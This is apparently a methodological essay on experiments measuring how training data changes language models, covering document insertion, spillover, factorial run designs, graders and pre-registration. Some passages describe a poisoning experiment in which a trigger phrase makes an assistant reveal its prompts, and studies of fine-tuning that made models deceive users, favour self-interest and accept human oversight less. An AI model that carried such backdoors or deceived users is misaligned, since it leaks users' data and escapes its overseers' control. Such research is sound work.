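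Most of the documents were papers from the preprint archive arXiv, Wikipedia pages, and posts from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. The researchers grouped the candidate documents by kind and length, sorted each group by how difficult the model found the text before midtraining, and paired adjacent documents. They then flipped a coin for each pair to choose which document to insert. Matching makes the two documents similar, and the random choice ensures that the remaining differences don't systematically favour either the inserted documents or those left out.

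The inserted documents replaced ordinary text at 0.197% of the positions in the data order. The control was the Allen Institute for AI's released run with the same seed.

Before training, they compared all the inserted chunks with the planned text, and 20,000 unchanged chunks with the original files. They repeated a smaller version of this check before each of the run's five launches. After training, they confirmed that all 12,414 copies of the inserted documents were in the right places. The program had kept its log of the data order only for the last quarter of the run, and the order in that quarter matched the plan.

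The audit also found that the displaced text included original Wikipedia pages whose edited versions were part of the experiment, so the control run had trained on related text that the treated run lacked. This flaw involved 49 documents, and its effect had no consistent direction. The main analysis excludes the edited pages.

If *g* is a document's gain in log-probability per token, treated model minus control, the estimated effect over *N* pairs is

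$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g(\text{inserted}_i) - g(\text{held out}_i)\right].$$

The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, with one exposure each. The effect was 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), so the model gave the right tokens about 2.2% more probability on average. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs.

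The coin flips also provide a significance test. If insertion had no effect, each document's gain would have been the same however the coin landed, and the opposite flip would only have reversed the sign of the pair's difference. The test therefore reverses signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. With ten pairs, for example, there are 1,024 combinations of signs. If all ten differences are positive, only one combination gives an average that large, so the one-sided *p*-value is about 0.001. In the OLMo 2 study, none of 100,000 random combinations reached the observed average, which was 40 standard deviations from zero.

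### More exposures, more training

For the arXiv papers that the researchers inserted several times, the effect per exposure stayed nearly constant.

| Exposures | Effect (nats per token) | Effect per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.023 |

The test had about 100 pairs at each of the four middle levels and 40 at the highest. The effect showed no sign of levelling off, but the test stopped at 32 exposures.

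The effect of a single exposure faded with further training. After 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 68% of the peak effect remained, falling to 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 steps and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Measuring only the final model would have missed this decline, because documents inserted early had a higher peak effect but lost more of it.

The researchers then gave both models the same official post-training. The effect fell to 0.0155 nats after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 0.0199 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. After reinforcement learning, in which each model learned from its own answers, it was 0.0196, or 89% of its original size. The effects for individual documents changed much more than this average did. Across pairs, the correlation between the effects before and after post-training was only 0.32, so the documents with the clearest traces were often different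 ones by the end.

The estimate was again 0.0221 with a released control run that used another seed. The same two models score both documents in a pair, so a change that affects all similar text equally cancels out. The different seed contributed only about 12% of the variance in the pair differences. However, only one treated run exists, so the confidence interval does not show how much the effect would vary across treated runs with different seeds.

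### When documents affect each other

Within-run comparisons usually assume no interference, meaning that training on one document does not change the outcome for another. This assumption is doubtful for any neural network, because all documents change the same weights. König and colleagues regard interference as the central threat to single-run designs and say that researchers have given it little attention.

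The OLMo 2 study shows how large the problem can be. The treated model predicted the held-out documents better than the control model did, even though neither model had trained on them.

| Kind of document | Gain of held-out documents (nats per token) | Further gain from one insertion |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.0421 | 0.0232 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 | 0.018 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.0066 | 0.0251 |

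ArXiv papers supplied 90% of the inserted tokens, and the model's predictions improved most on arXiv papers it had never seen. They also improved by 0.0440 nats on a separate pool of papers that were neither inserted nor paired, so the improvement was not limited to close matches. The model had probably become better at predicting scientific papers in general.

Part of the gain could still come from differences in hardware and software between the treated and control runs. The number of GPUs alone probably doesn't explain it. Two of the institute's own runs used different seeds and different numbers of GPUs (256 and 64), and their predictions on uninserted text differed by an average of only 0.0001 nats. But those two runs shared software settings that differed from the treated run's, so comparing them can't rule out a software effect.

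An inserted arXiv paper gained about 0.065 nats in total, which has two parts:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{spillover} = 0.023 + 0.042.$$

The direct effect comes from training on the paper itself, and the spillover comes from training on the other documents. A within-run comparison estimates only the direct effect, which here is just over a third of the total effect.

Whether that is the right figure depends on the research question. To find out whether a model trained on particular papers, an investigator has to subtract the spillover, because training on other papers in the same field would have produced it too. But a developer who wants to know how adding the whole collection changed the model should count the spillover as part of the effect.

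The direct effect can also depend on what else is in the data. If a model has already learned from thousands of papers how scientific articles are written, one more paper may add less than it would alone. So Banaei and colleagues describe their estimate as the result of inserting all the documents together.

Choosing markers (canaries) that have little in common can reduce interference. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) recommends ones that strongly affect their own scores and barely affect each other's. An experimenter testing a real source can't redesign its text, but can measure the interference by training a control run without any of its documents, or by comparing runs that contain different shares of them. If held-out documents score higher when the run contains 90% of the collection than when it contains 10%, the difference is due to interference.

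### Using an earlier checkpoint as the comparison

If the experimenter chooses which documents to insert by coin flip, they can estimate the direct effect without a control run. The final model's scores alone would give the right answer on average, but the estimate would be noisy because documents vary so much in difficulty. Subtracting each document's score at a checkpoint saved before the insertions removes much of this noise.

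In the OLMo 2 study, this comparison needed 87 pairs to detect the effect reliably, while the comparison with the same-seed control run needed 13. But the study had 4,832 pairs, so even the weaker comparison puts the effect about 19 standard errors from zero.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, apply a similar idea to models that other people have already trained, where nobody assigned documents by coin flip. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics. It compares the change in the model's predictions on a batch of training text with the change on held-out text:

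$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{trained}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{held out}}.$$

Suppose the log-probability per token of some documents rises from −2.90 to −2.80 after the model trains on them, while that of held-out documents rises from −2.95 to −2.88. The trained documents improved by 0.10 and the held-out ones by 0.07, so the estimated effect is 0.03 nats. The two groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning the two groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. It also assumes *no anticipation*, meaning a document has no effect before the model trains on it. An earlier copy of the document in the data would undermine this assumption.

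Lesci and colleagues studied the public Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. Training on a batch had a larger immediate effect when the learning rate was higher. In most models, part of this effect remained and levelled off after about 25,000 steps, but the smallest model showed no detectable lasting effect. Larger models memorised more, and the pattern over time in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the largest one well.

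Parallel trends is plausible for Pythia because its training data was shuffled, so each batch is roughly a random sample of the same mixture. It is much less plausible for a source that covers a single field. If Banaei and colleagues had compared gains on inserted arXiv papers with gains on held-out StackExchange posts, their estimate would have been about 0.059 nats, two and a half times the within-pair effect. The surest way to avoid this error is to choose the held-out documents from the source itself by coin flip.

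### Ten experiments in one run

*Train Once, Answer All* goes further and puts whole experiments into the same training run. Besides the deletion test from the first section, it contains nine others. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 210 billion tokens, and the ten experiments changed 1.8% of them. The baseline was the corresponding OLMo 2 model, which had the same starting weights and otherwise the same batches. These are some of the experiments:

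| Experiment | Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark contamination | Test questions with their answers, repeated up to 144 times | Overfitting of about 1 point with 4 repetitions and 19 points with 144 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Synthetic problems, 0.09% of the data | Higher accuracy, even on problems somewhat longer than those in training |
| Poisoning | Conversations in which a trigger phrase makes the assistant repeat the user's prompt | The trigger made the model reveal much more of its prompts |
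| New knowledge | Texts about invented people and places | Correct answers to 25% of factual questions |
| Forgetting | Three or more whole batches exchanged for other text | The model's fit to each batch improved sharply, then mostly returned to its previous level |

Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reached the same broad conclusions as the originals. This is some evidence that sharing a run did not distort the results. The comparison would not reveal a moderate distortion, because Bordt and Pawelczyk used a different model and checked whether the findings were similar, not whether the effects were the same size.

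The approach requires the experiments to be independent. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the outcome of experiment *i* when the run contains the set *S* of experiments. The experiments are independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

for every experiment *i* and every set *T* of the others, where the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. The poisoning result, for example, must not depend on whether the run also contains the mathematical problems. If this holds for all ten, the difference between a run with every experiment and a run with none gives the same answers, on average, as testing each experiment separately.

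Bordt and Pawelczyk propose a test for dependence between experiments that takes little computing power. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they train for 100 steps with about 1% of the data coming from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the others. They repeat this for each experiment, and once more with all of them together. To see how much the scores fluctuate anyway, they train for 2,000 steps without any changes and measure the scores every 100 steps. They count a change as significant only if it exceeds the range of these fluctuations.

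They first tried the test on benchmarks, where they expected to find dependence. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, which shows that the test can detect dependence. They found no significant dependence among their own experiments, and the result was the same with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

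This makes large, immediate interactions unlikely, but the test could miss small ones or those that build up over a long run. It also could not include the deletion test, because the checkpoint had already trained on the text that the deletion test removes. The experiment on new knowledge could also hide an interaction, because every 1,000 steps a program measured how well the model knew the invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared. If another experiment had helped or hindered this learning, the program would have compensated, and the final score might have looked normal.

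The ten experiments barely changed the model's general performance. On 10,000 questions that were not part of any experiment, it scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the baseline. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend shared training runs for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data. They advise caution if an experiment changes a large part of the data or if two experiments target similar behaviour.

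A shared run does not add replication for outcomes that have one value per model. In the contamination experiment, the researchers could compare many test questions that were repeated different numbers of times, but the evidence on accuracy on the mathematical problems still comes from one treated run and one control run.

### Behaviours with one value per model

General dispositions are the hardest outcomes to study within a single training run. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 stories about deceitful machines and flips a coin for each, so that about 500 enter the training data. The finished model deceives its user in 30% of test conversations. The inserted and held-out stories do not have separate deception rates, so the experimenter has nothing to compare. The experimenter could show that the model predicts the inserted stories better, but not that they made it more deceptive. Any effect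 on deception would be entirely spillover from the training text to the model's other behaviour.

A within-run design is possible if the behaviour can differ by topic, for example if the model can learn to deceive people about medicine but not about law. The experimenter could form 20 pairs of similar topics and randomly choose one topic in each pair for the stories. Suppose the model then deceives in 30% of conversations about the chosen topics and 26% of conversations about the others, while a model trained without the stories deceives in 20% of both. The within-run comparison gives an effect of 4 points, although the stories raised the rate on the chosen topics by 10 points, because they also raised it on the other topics by 6.

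If the habit had spread completely, both groups of topics would have had a rate of 30%, and the comparison would have shown no effect, just as if the stories had done nothing. Within-run designs are therefore misleading for the behaviours that generalise most, unless the experimenter also has a control run.

### Randomising sources across runs

For a general disposition, the experimenter has to assign sources to separate runs, but each run can test several sources at once. Suppose there are seven sources and enough money for eight runs. One plan is to train a control run without any of the sources and one run with each. Each estimated effect is then the difference between two single runs, so its variance is 2σ², where σ² is the variance between runs.

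A factorial design uses the same eight runs more efficiently by including different combinations of sources. In the design below, each source is in four runs and absent from the other four. The right-hand column gives invented deception rates, with no chance variation.

| Run | Sources included | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10% |
| 2 | A, D, E, G | 30% |
| 3 | B, D, F, G | 30% |
| 4 | C, E, F, G | 10% |
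| 5 | A, B, E, F | 32% |
| 6 | A, C, D, F | 30% |
| 7 | B, C, D, E | 30% |
| 8 | A, B, C, G | 32% |

The estimated effect of a source is the average of the four runs with it minus the average of the four without it. Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2},$$

a quarter of the variance under the obvious plan. If runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error falls from 2.8 to 1.4 points. To reach this precision by testing the sources one at a time, with four control runs and four runs per source, the experimenter would need 32 runs.

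The design works because every run helps to estimate every effect. Two of the four runs with source A also contain B, and so do two of the four runs without A. The same is true of every other pair of sources. If the effects simply add up, B shifts the average of the runs with A and the average of the runs without A equally, so it cancels out of the difference.

This cancellation fails when sources interact. In the table, A is the forum archive and B is the story collection from the earlier example of overlapping sources, and the other five sources have no effect. Runs with A average 31% and runs without it average 20%, so A's estimated effect is 11 points. This is the correct average of A's effect over runs with and without B. B's estimated effect is also 11 points, and the estimates for C, E, F and G are correctly zero.

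Source D is a collection of recipes that has no effect on deception, but the four runs with it average a 30% deception rate and the four without it average 21%, so recipes appear to raise the rate by 9 points. This happens because every run with D contains only one of A and B, while the runs without D contain either both or neither. A and B overlap, so either one alone has almost the full effect of both. The design cannot distinguish the effect of D from the interaction between A and B.

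Repeating the same eight runs with new seeds would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. The experimenter can correct it by adding eight runs, each of which includes the sources that one of the original runs left out and leaves out those it included. In the new runs, D is in those that contain both A and B or neither, and its estimated effect is minus 9 points. Over all 16 runs, the two errors cancel and the estimate is zero.

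Testing fewer sources also helps. The protection that eight runs can offer depends on how many sources they have to cover:

| Sources in eight runs | Design | What interactions can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every combination once | The experimenter can estimate all of them |
| 4 | Columns A, B, C and G of the design above | Interactions between two sources can't distort the estimate for a single source, but some are indistinguishable from each other |
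| 5 to 7 | Some or all of the seven columns | An interaction between two sources can look like the effect of another |

With seven sources, the eight runs are also only enough to estimate the seven effects and the overall average, not the noise. The experimenter then needs to take a standard deviation from earlier runs or repeat some of the combinations.

The runs should also be budget-matched, which is more complicated when each contains a different combination of sources. The simplest solution is to reserve fixed positions in the data order for each source and prepare separate replacement material for each. Leaving out the recipes then changes only what fills the recipes' positions, and every other source keeps its share. The experimenter should assign the combinations to seeds and machines at random, so that an unusual seed or a faulty machine is no more likely to affect the runs with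 a given source than those without it.

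## Which outcomes should be fixed in advance, and how should the result be analysed?

Even with well-designed runs, the result can depend on what is measured. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers. One copy trained only on correct answers, and another trained on data in which three quarters of the answers were subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested whether both copies would turn down resources or powers that a task did not require, which was unrelated to the medical training.

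With reasoning switched on, the copy trained on harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than the other copy, a difference well within the noise. The gap was 30.4 points when the same weights were tested with reasoning switched off.

Both figures are correct. A developer needs the first if its product always reasons, and the second if customers can switch reasoning off to save money. The result also affects how to interpret OpenAI's finding that the effects of documents about AI faded on distant tests. OpenAI prompted its models to reason before every answer, so the same tests without reasoning might have shown larger differences.

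### From the source's own text to realistic tasks

Possible outcomes form a ladder, from the text of the source at the bottom to the model's everyday work at the top. For the invented forum archive with its tales of deceitful machines, it could look like this:

| Outcome | Example | What a change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the source's own text | Probability that the model gives to the archive's threads | The text reached the model and left a trace |
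| Likelihood of similar unseen text | Probability of threads from another forum | The model learned the genre or subject |
| Questions about the content | Events described in the threads | The model can use the information |
| Choices in similar situations | Multiple-choice questions about a machine tempted to lie | The message affects answers in familiar settings |
| Open-ended answers on other subjects | Honesty in conversations about cooking or tax | The source changed a more general tendency |
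| Realistic tasks with several steps | Whether the model falsifies a log while repairing software | The change reaches the work that people give the model |

The primary outcome should be on the same rung as the claim. König and colleagues warn that researchers who use an easier-to-measure substitute can end up answering the wrong causal question. Their example is estimating a benchmark score from a small subset of its questions, which fails for the best-performing models. Outcomes on lower rungs are still useful as manipulation checks, especially when the primary outcome does not change.

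Outcomes on the same rung can also differ widely. With reasoning off, the copy of Qwen trained only on harmful advice scored 43 points worse on self-interest, but 17 points worse on accepting human oversight, than the copy trained on correct advice. Neither subject has much to do with medicine. In a pilot study of seven such dispositions, Kaplan found that the overall score did not change, although two of the seven shifted clearly. An average over many behaviours is therefore a poor primary outcome unless the claim is about the average.

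### Outcomes that should stay the same

A negative-control outcome is one that the source should not affect. For the forum archive, it could be accuracy on chemistry questions, provided that neither the threads nor their replacement material contain any chemistry. If the treated runs also do worse on these questions, the cause may be a broad change in the model or a fault in the runs, such as a wrong learning rate. The questions have to be hard enough to reveal such a fault, which a test on which every model scores 99% would probably miss.

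General-capability tests serve another purpose, because a weaker model can look like a model with different values. Suppose a test offers one honest and one deceptive option. Two models both choose deception in 10% of the questions they understand and guess on the rest. The control model understands 90% of the questions and the treated model only 60%. Their deception rates are then

$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 14\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 26\%.$$

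The 12-point difference comes entirely from understanding. A few factual questions about each scenario, or a general test of reading or reasoning, would reveal this.

OpenAI tested its three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on programming-contest problems. It found no significant differences in general capability, so a large gap in ability is unlikely to explain the models' alignment scores.

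The experimenter should report capability scores next to the primary outcome but not adjust the outcome for them. If the source made the model weaker and the weakness made it less honest, the drop in honesty is part of the source's total effect, and adjusting for capability would remove it.

### Fixed prompts and settings

The outcome also includes the wording of the prompt and the settings for generating answers. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The 2,430 versions of the test differed in the model, the prompt, the question, the size and presentation of the number, and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from the reverse of the human bias to an effect stronger than people usually show. Some of this spread reflects real differences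 between the nine models, but a researcher who reported only a few versions could have supported almost any conclusion.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can change the effect being measured. Suppose the control model has a 40% probability of lying on each yes-or-no question, and the treated model has a 48% probability. At temperature zero, neither model ever lies, so the 8-point effect disappears. If the probabilities were 48% and 56%, the effect would instead grow from 8 points to 100, because the treated model would always lie and the control model never would.

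Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise without changing the behaviour. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a second answer cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in the answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging often helps a lot. Averaging answers cannot reduce the variation between training runs.

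When a study has one run per arm, its error bars come from the questions alone, so the analysis should account for related questions. Miller found that accounting for the similarity between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on a reading test. Kaplan tested six paraphrases of each question, and therefore used the question rather than the paraphrase as the unit of analysis.

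### Graders and their errors

Open-ended answers need a grader, either a person or another language model, that cannot see which run an answer came from. The experimenter should remove the labels, shuffle the answers from all the runs, and grade them together with one fixed version of the grader and its instructions. The models should also answer on the same hardware, because Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

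An automated grader can be consistent without being accurate. Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice. To check accuracy, Kaplan labelled 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled 60, both without seeing the grader's labels. When a reply took a clear position, the grader's label matched theirs 96% of the time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a person checked only 20 replies.

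Let *s* be the share of deceptive replies that the grader catches and *f* the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags. If both are the same in each arm, then

$$\text{measured difference} = (s - f) \times \text{true difference}.$$

Kaplan's grader for medical advice labelled every correct answer in a test set as safe but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. It found harmful advice in 54% of the answers from the copy of Qwen trained only on such advice, with reasoning off. If the grader had the same error rates on those answers, about 70% of them were actually harmful.

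Kaplan argues that a grader's blind spots cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change. This is true if the bias is constant. A grader that misses a fixed share of bad replies understates the difference, but does not create one where none exists.

The more serious problem arises when the source changes the model's style. Suppose a grader catches 90% of lies in plain prose but only 70% in forum slang, and never flags an honest reply. If both models lie in 30% of conversations, the measured rate will be 27% for the model that writes plain prose and 21% for the one that writes slang, so the forum archive will appear to make the model more honest. Removing the labels cannot prevent this, because the style remains visible.

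The remedy is to hand-label a random sample from each arm and estimate the grader's errors separately for each arm. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that corrects results for a grader's errors in evaluations of 15 to 100 items.

### What to write down before training

Testing a trained model takes much less compute than training one, so an experimenter with 16 trained models can try dozens of prompts, checkpoints and scores in an afternoon and report whichever combination shows the clearest difference.

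The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of prompt. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the score they had specified in advance identified 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false alarm rate, and a different score identified 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised these figures to 16.5% and 31.4% respectively. All of these are legitimate analyses of the same models, and the researchers label the later ones as exploratory. A reader who saw only the 31.4% figure would think detection worked much better than the planned analysis showed.

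Pre-registration means publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting the data. Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents asks for exact model versions, verbatim prompts, the grader's instructions and the rules for leaving out responses. A plan for testing the forum archive could contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training on the archive changes the assistant's deception rate |
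| Primary outcome | Share of 4,000 fixed test conversations in which the assistant deceives its user |
| Settings | Listed prompts, temperature 0.7, reasoning off, at most 2,000 tokens per reply |
| Grader | Named version and full instructions; refusals count as not deceptive |
| Checkpoint | The final one after post-training |
| Exclusions | Only runs that a hardware fault stops before any evaluation; repeat the whole pair |
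| Smallest effect that matters | 3 percentage points |
| Analysis | Mean paired difference, 95% *t* interval, sign-flip test, equivalence test against ±3 points |
| Stopping rule | Eight pairs, with no comparison of the arms before all are complete |
| Other outcomes | Four named secondary outcomes with a correction for multiple tests; all others exploratory |
| Pilot history | Two pilot runs and 15 versions of the prompts, with no pilot data in the analysis |

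The stopping rule prevents the common error of testing repeatedly without adjusting the significance level. If the source has no effect and the experimenter tests at the 5% level after four pairs and again after eight, the chance of a false finding is about 8%. An experimenter who wants the option of stopping early can plan for it, for example by using a 2.5% level for each of the two tests.

Fixing the checkpoint in advance is just as necessary. Speck and Shepard found a clear effect on their passages 50 steps after the exposure and none at the end, so choosing the checkpoint afterwards could have supported a conclusion of either an effect or no effect.

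Machine-learning researchers have discussed pre-registration for several years. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drew up pre-registration questions for different kinds of language-processing study and argued for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops that accepted only pre-registered work.

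*Characterize Then Distill* (2026), for example, tests whether a small model uses the clinical evidence in a patient's notes by rewriting the notes to support a different answer. It also includes two control edits that should not matter. The study fixed one primary comparison and a minimum effect of 0.10 in advance, and it dates later changes to the plan. The comparison averages three seed-matched pairs within each patient's case and treats the case as the unit of analysis, so it supports conclusions about new patients more than about new seeds.

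Speck and Shepard registered their contrast in dated entries in their code repository. This is better than an unpublished plan, but an independent registry provides stronger evidence because a repository's owner can alter its dates. They also disclose that they registered the contrast as a test of truth and reinterpreted it as a test of familiarity after seeing the result.

### A worked analysis of eight pairs

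Suppose the experimenter carries out the plan for the forum archive and gets these invented deception rates:

| Pair | Treated run | Control run | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4% | 21.2% | 6.2 |
| 2 | 22.9% | 19.8% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 26.0% | 18.6% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 21.7% | 22.5% | −0.8 |
| 5 | 24.3% | 19.3% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 26.2% | 22.1% | 4.1 |
| 7 | 27.1% | 18.8% | 8.3 |
| 8 | 22.4% | 19.7% | 2.7 |

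The differences add up to 36.0, so their mean is 4.5 points. To find their standard deviation, the experimenter subtracts the mean from each difference, squares the results, adds them up, divides by seven and takes the square root:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{59.44}{7}} = 2.91, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{2.91}{\sqrt{8}} = 1.03.$$

With eight pairs, the *t* distribution gives a multiplier of 2.365 for a 95% interval:

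$$4.5 \pm 2.365 \times 1.03 = 2.1 \text{ to } 6.9 \text{ points}.$$

The interval excludes zero, and the corresponding *p*-value is about 0.003. The interval already includes the noise from the finite number of test conversations, because that noise contributes to the spread of the eight differences.

The *t* interval assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which can't be verified with only eight values. The sign-flip test doesn't need this assumption. Banaei and colleagues used it for pairs of documents, and it also works for pairs of runs. Eight pairs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs, all equally likely if the source made no difference.

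The experimenter counts the combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as 36.0. If all eight differences were positive, the total would be 37.6. Making the 0.8 negative gives the observed 36.0, and making any other difference negative brings the total below that. Two combinations therefore reach 36.0 or more, and their mirror images reach −36.0 or less:

$$p = \frac{4}{256} = 0.016.$$

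Both tests suggest an effect. The sign-flip test gives the larger *p*-value partly because eight pairs can never produce one below 2/256, or 0.008. The test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level, because with five the minimum is 2/32, or 0.063, even if all five differences are in the same direction.

Treating the runs as two independent groups of eight would give an interval of 2.5 to 6.5 points, slightly narrower than the paired one. The experimenter should report the paired interval because the plan specified the paired analysis.

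### An effect, a negligible effect or no decision

A significance test shows only whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were zero. A non-significant result can mean that the effect is tiny or that the experiment was too noisy to detect it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", and that almost all of them drew this conclusion from a non-significant result.

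An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. With δ for the smallest effect that matters and *d̄* for the mean difference, the experimenter calculates

$$t_L = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{\text{standard error}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar d - \delta}{\text{standard error}}.$$

The experimenter runs one test of whether the effect is above −δ and another of whether it is below δ. If both are significant at the 5% level, they can call the effect negligible. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

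Suppose three more sources were each tested in a separate experiment with eight pairs, and that the smallest effect that matters is 3 points for all of them.

| Source | Mean difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum archive | 4.5 | 2.1 to 6.9 | 2.5 to 6.5 | An effect |
| Recipes | 0.4 | −2.0 to 2.8 | −1.5 to 2.3 | Negligible |
| Novels | 1.8 | −0.6 to 4.2 | −0.1 to 3.7 | Undecided |
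| Software manuals | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 1.9 | Real but negligible |

For the recipes, the standard error is 1.03, so *t<sub>L</sub>* is 3.3 and *t<sub>U</sub>* is −2.5. Both are further from zero than the critical value of 1.895, so the experimenter can rule out effects of 3 points or more in either direction.

The results for recipes and novels are both non-significant, with *p*-values of about 0.71 and 0.12. Only the recipe result supports a claim that the source hardly matters. The novel data are consistent with either no effect or an increase of more than 3 points in the deception rate.

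The results for the manuals were much less noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their effect was significantly different from zero, but too small to matter.

The archive clearly raises the deception rate, but the interval for the increase extends down to 2.1 points. The experimenter could claim an effect of at least 3 points only if the whole interval lay above 3.

Establishing equivalence requires enough runs, just as establishing an effect does. If a source has no effect and its pairs are as noisy as those for the recipes, eight pairs would establish equivalence only about 70% of the time. For the novels, the experimenter should not add pairs one by one until the interval falls on one side or the other, but can instead run a new set with its own stopping rule.

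The conclusion depends heavily on δ. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, in which patients mark their pain on a 100-millimetre scale. The smallest difference that matters is 9 millimetres, because at that point patients say they feel slightly better. For a training source, the equivalent is the smallest change that would alter a decision, such as whether to release the model or buy the data.

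Where theory and practice provide no such limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This makes the study's limits explicit, but it works poorly for tests of training data. In the earlier example with three pairs, the smallest detectable effect was about 9 points. With that as δ, researchers could call an increase of several points in deception "negligible" because they had too few runs to justify a smaller δ.

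Equivalence also holds only for the outcome the experimenter tested. With reasoning on, the 95% interval for Kaplan's model trained on three-quarters harmful advice was −3.2 to 1.4 points. The 90% interval is narrower, so it lies well within ±5 points, a limit Kaplan used as a reference but acknowledges not setting before the measurements. By that standard the effect was negligible, but with reasoning off the same model differed by 30 points.

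### Several outcomes

If a source affects nothing and the experimenter tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Naming one primary outcome in advance avoids this problem for the main claim. The secondary outcomes need a correction for multiple testing if a significant result on any of them would count as an effect.

Holm's method is simple and works whether or not the outcomes are related. The experimenter sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose four secondary outcomes have *p*-values of 0.003, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The first is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and passes. The second is above 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so it and the remaining two fail. Without the correction,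 three of the four would have counted as significant.

If the list of outcomes is too long, the sign-flip test cannot give a significant result, however large the effect. With eight pairs, its smallest possible *p*-value is 0.0078, which is above Holm's first threshold for seven outcomes, 0.0071.

### Does a fixed plan prevent discovery?

Critics object that a fixed plan makes researchers miss unexpected findings. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) interviewed researchers about a proposed protocol. One was enthusiastic about pre-registration but worried that the protocol would not have fitted one of their earlier analyses, which had led to important insights about transformers, the networks behind language models. The concern is reasonable for training sources, because nobody can list in advance every behaviour that a source might change.

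Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore under a plan, as long as they label the exploration. They can report an unexpected result as exploratory and then test it in a new study with its own plan. A dishonest researcher could still explore first and register the successful analysis afterwards, which is why Vaccaro's template has researchers report their history of pilot tests. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a plan before the next model is released. Training experiments have the same protection if the experimenter registers the plan before training, because nobody can have tried out prompts on models that do not exist yet.

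Kaplan's study shows the value of the second test. After the pilot pointed to two of the seven dispositions, Kaplan wrote new questions for both and measured them again. For the model trained only on harmful advice, acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points in the pilot and 12 with the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal, because when an outcome is chosen for its large effect, chance has usually inflated that effect.

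An experimenter can use new questions to check whether a finding depends on the original wording, but must retrain with new seeds to check whether it depends on the original training run. Kaplan also repeated the fine-tuning with a second seed and found a drop of 12.4 points, which makes a lucky run an unlikely explanation.

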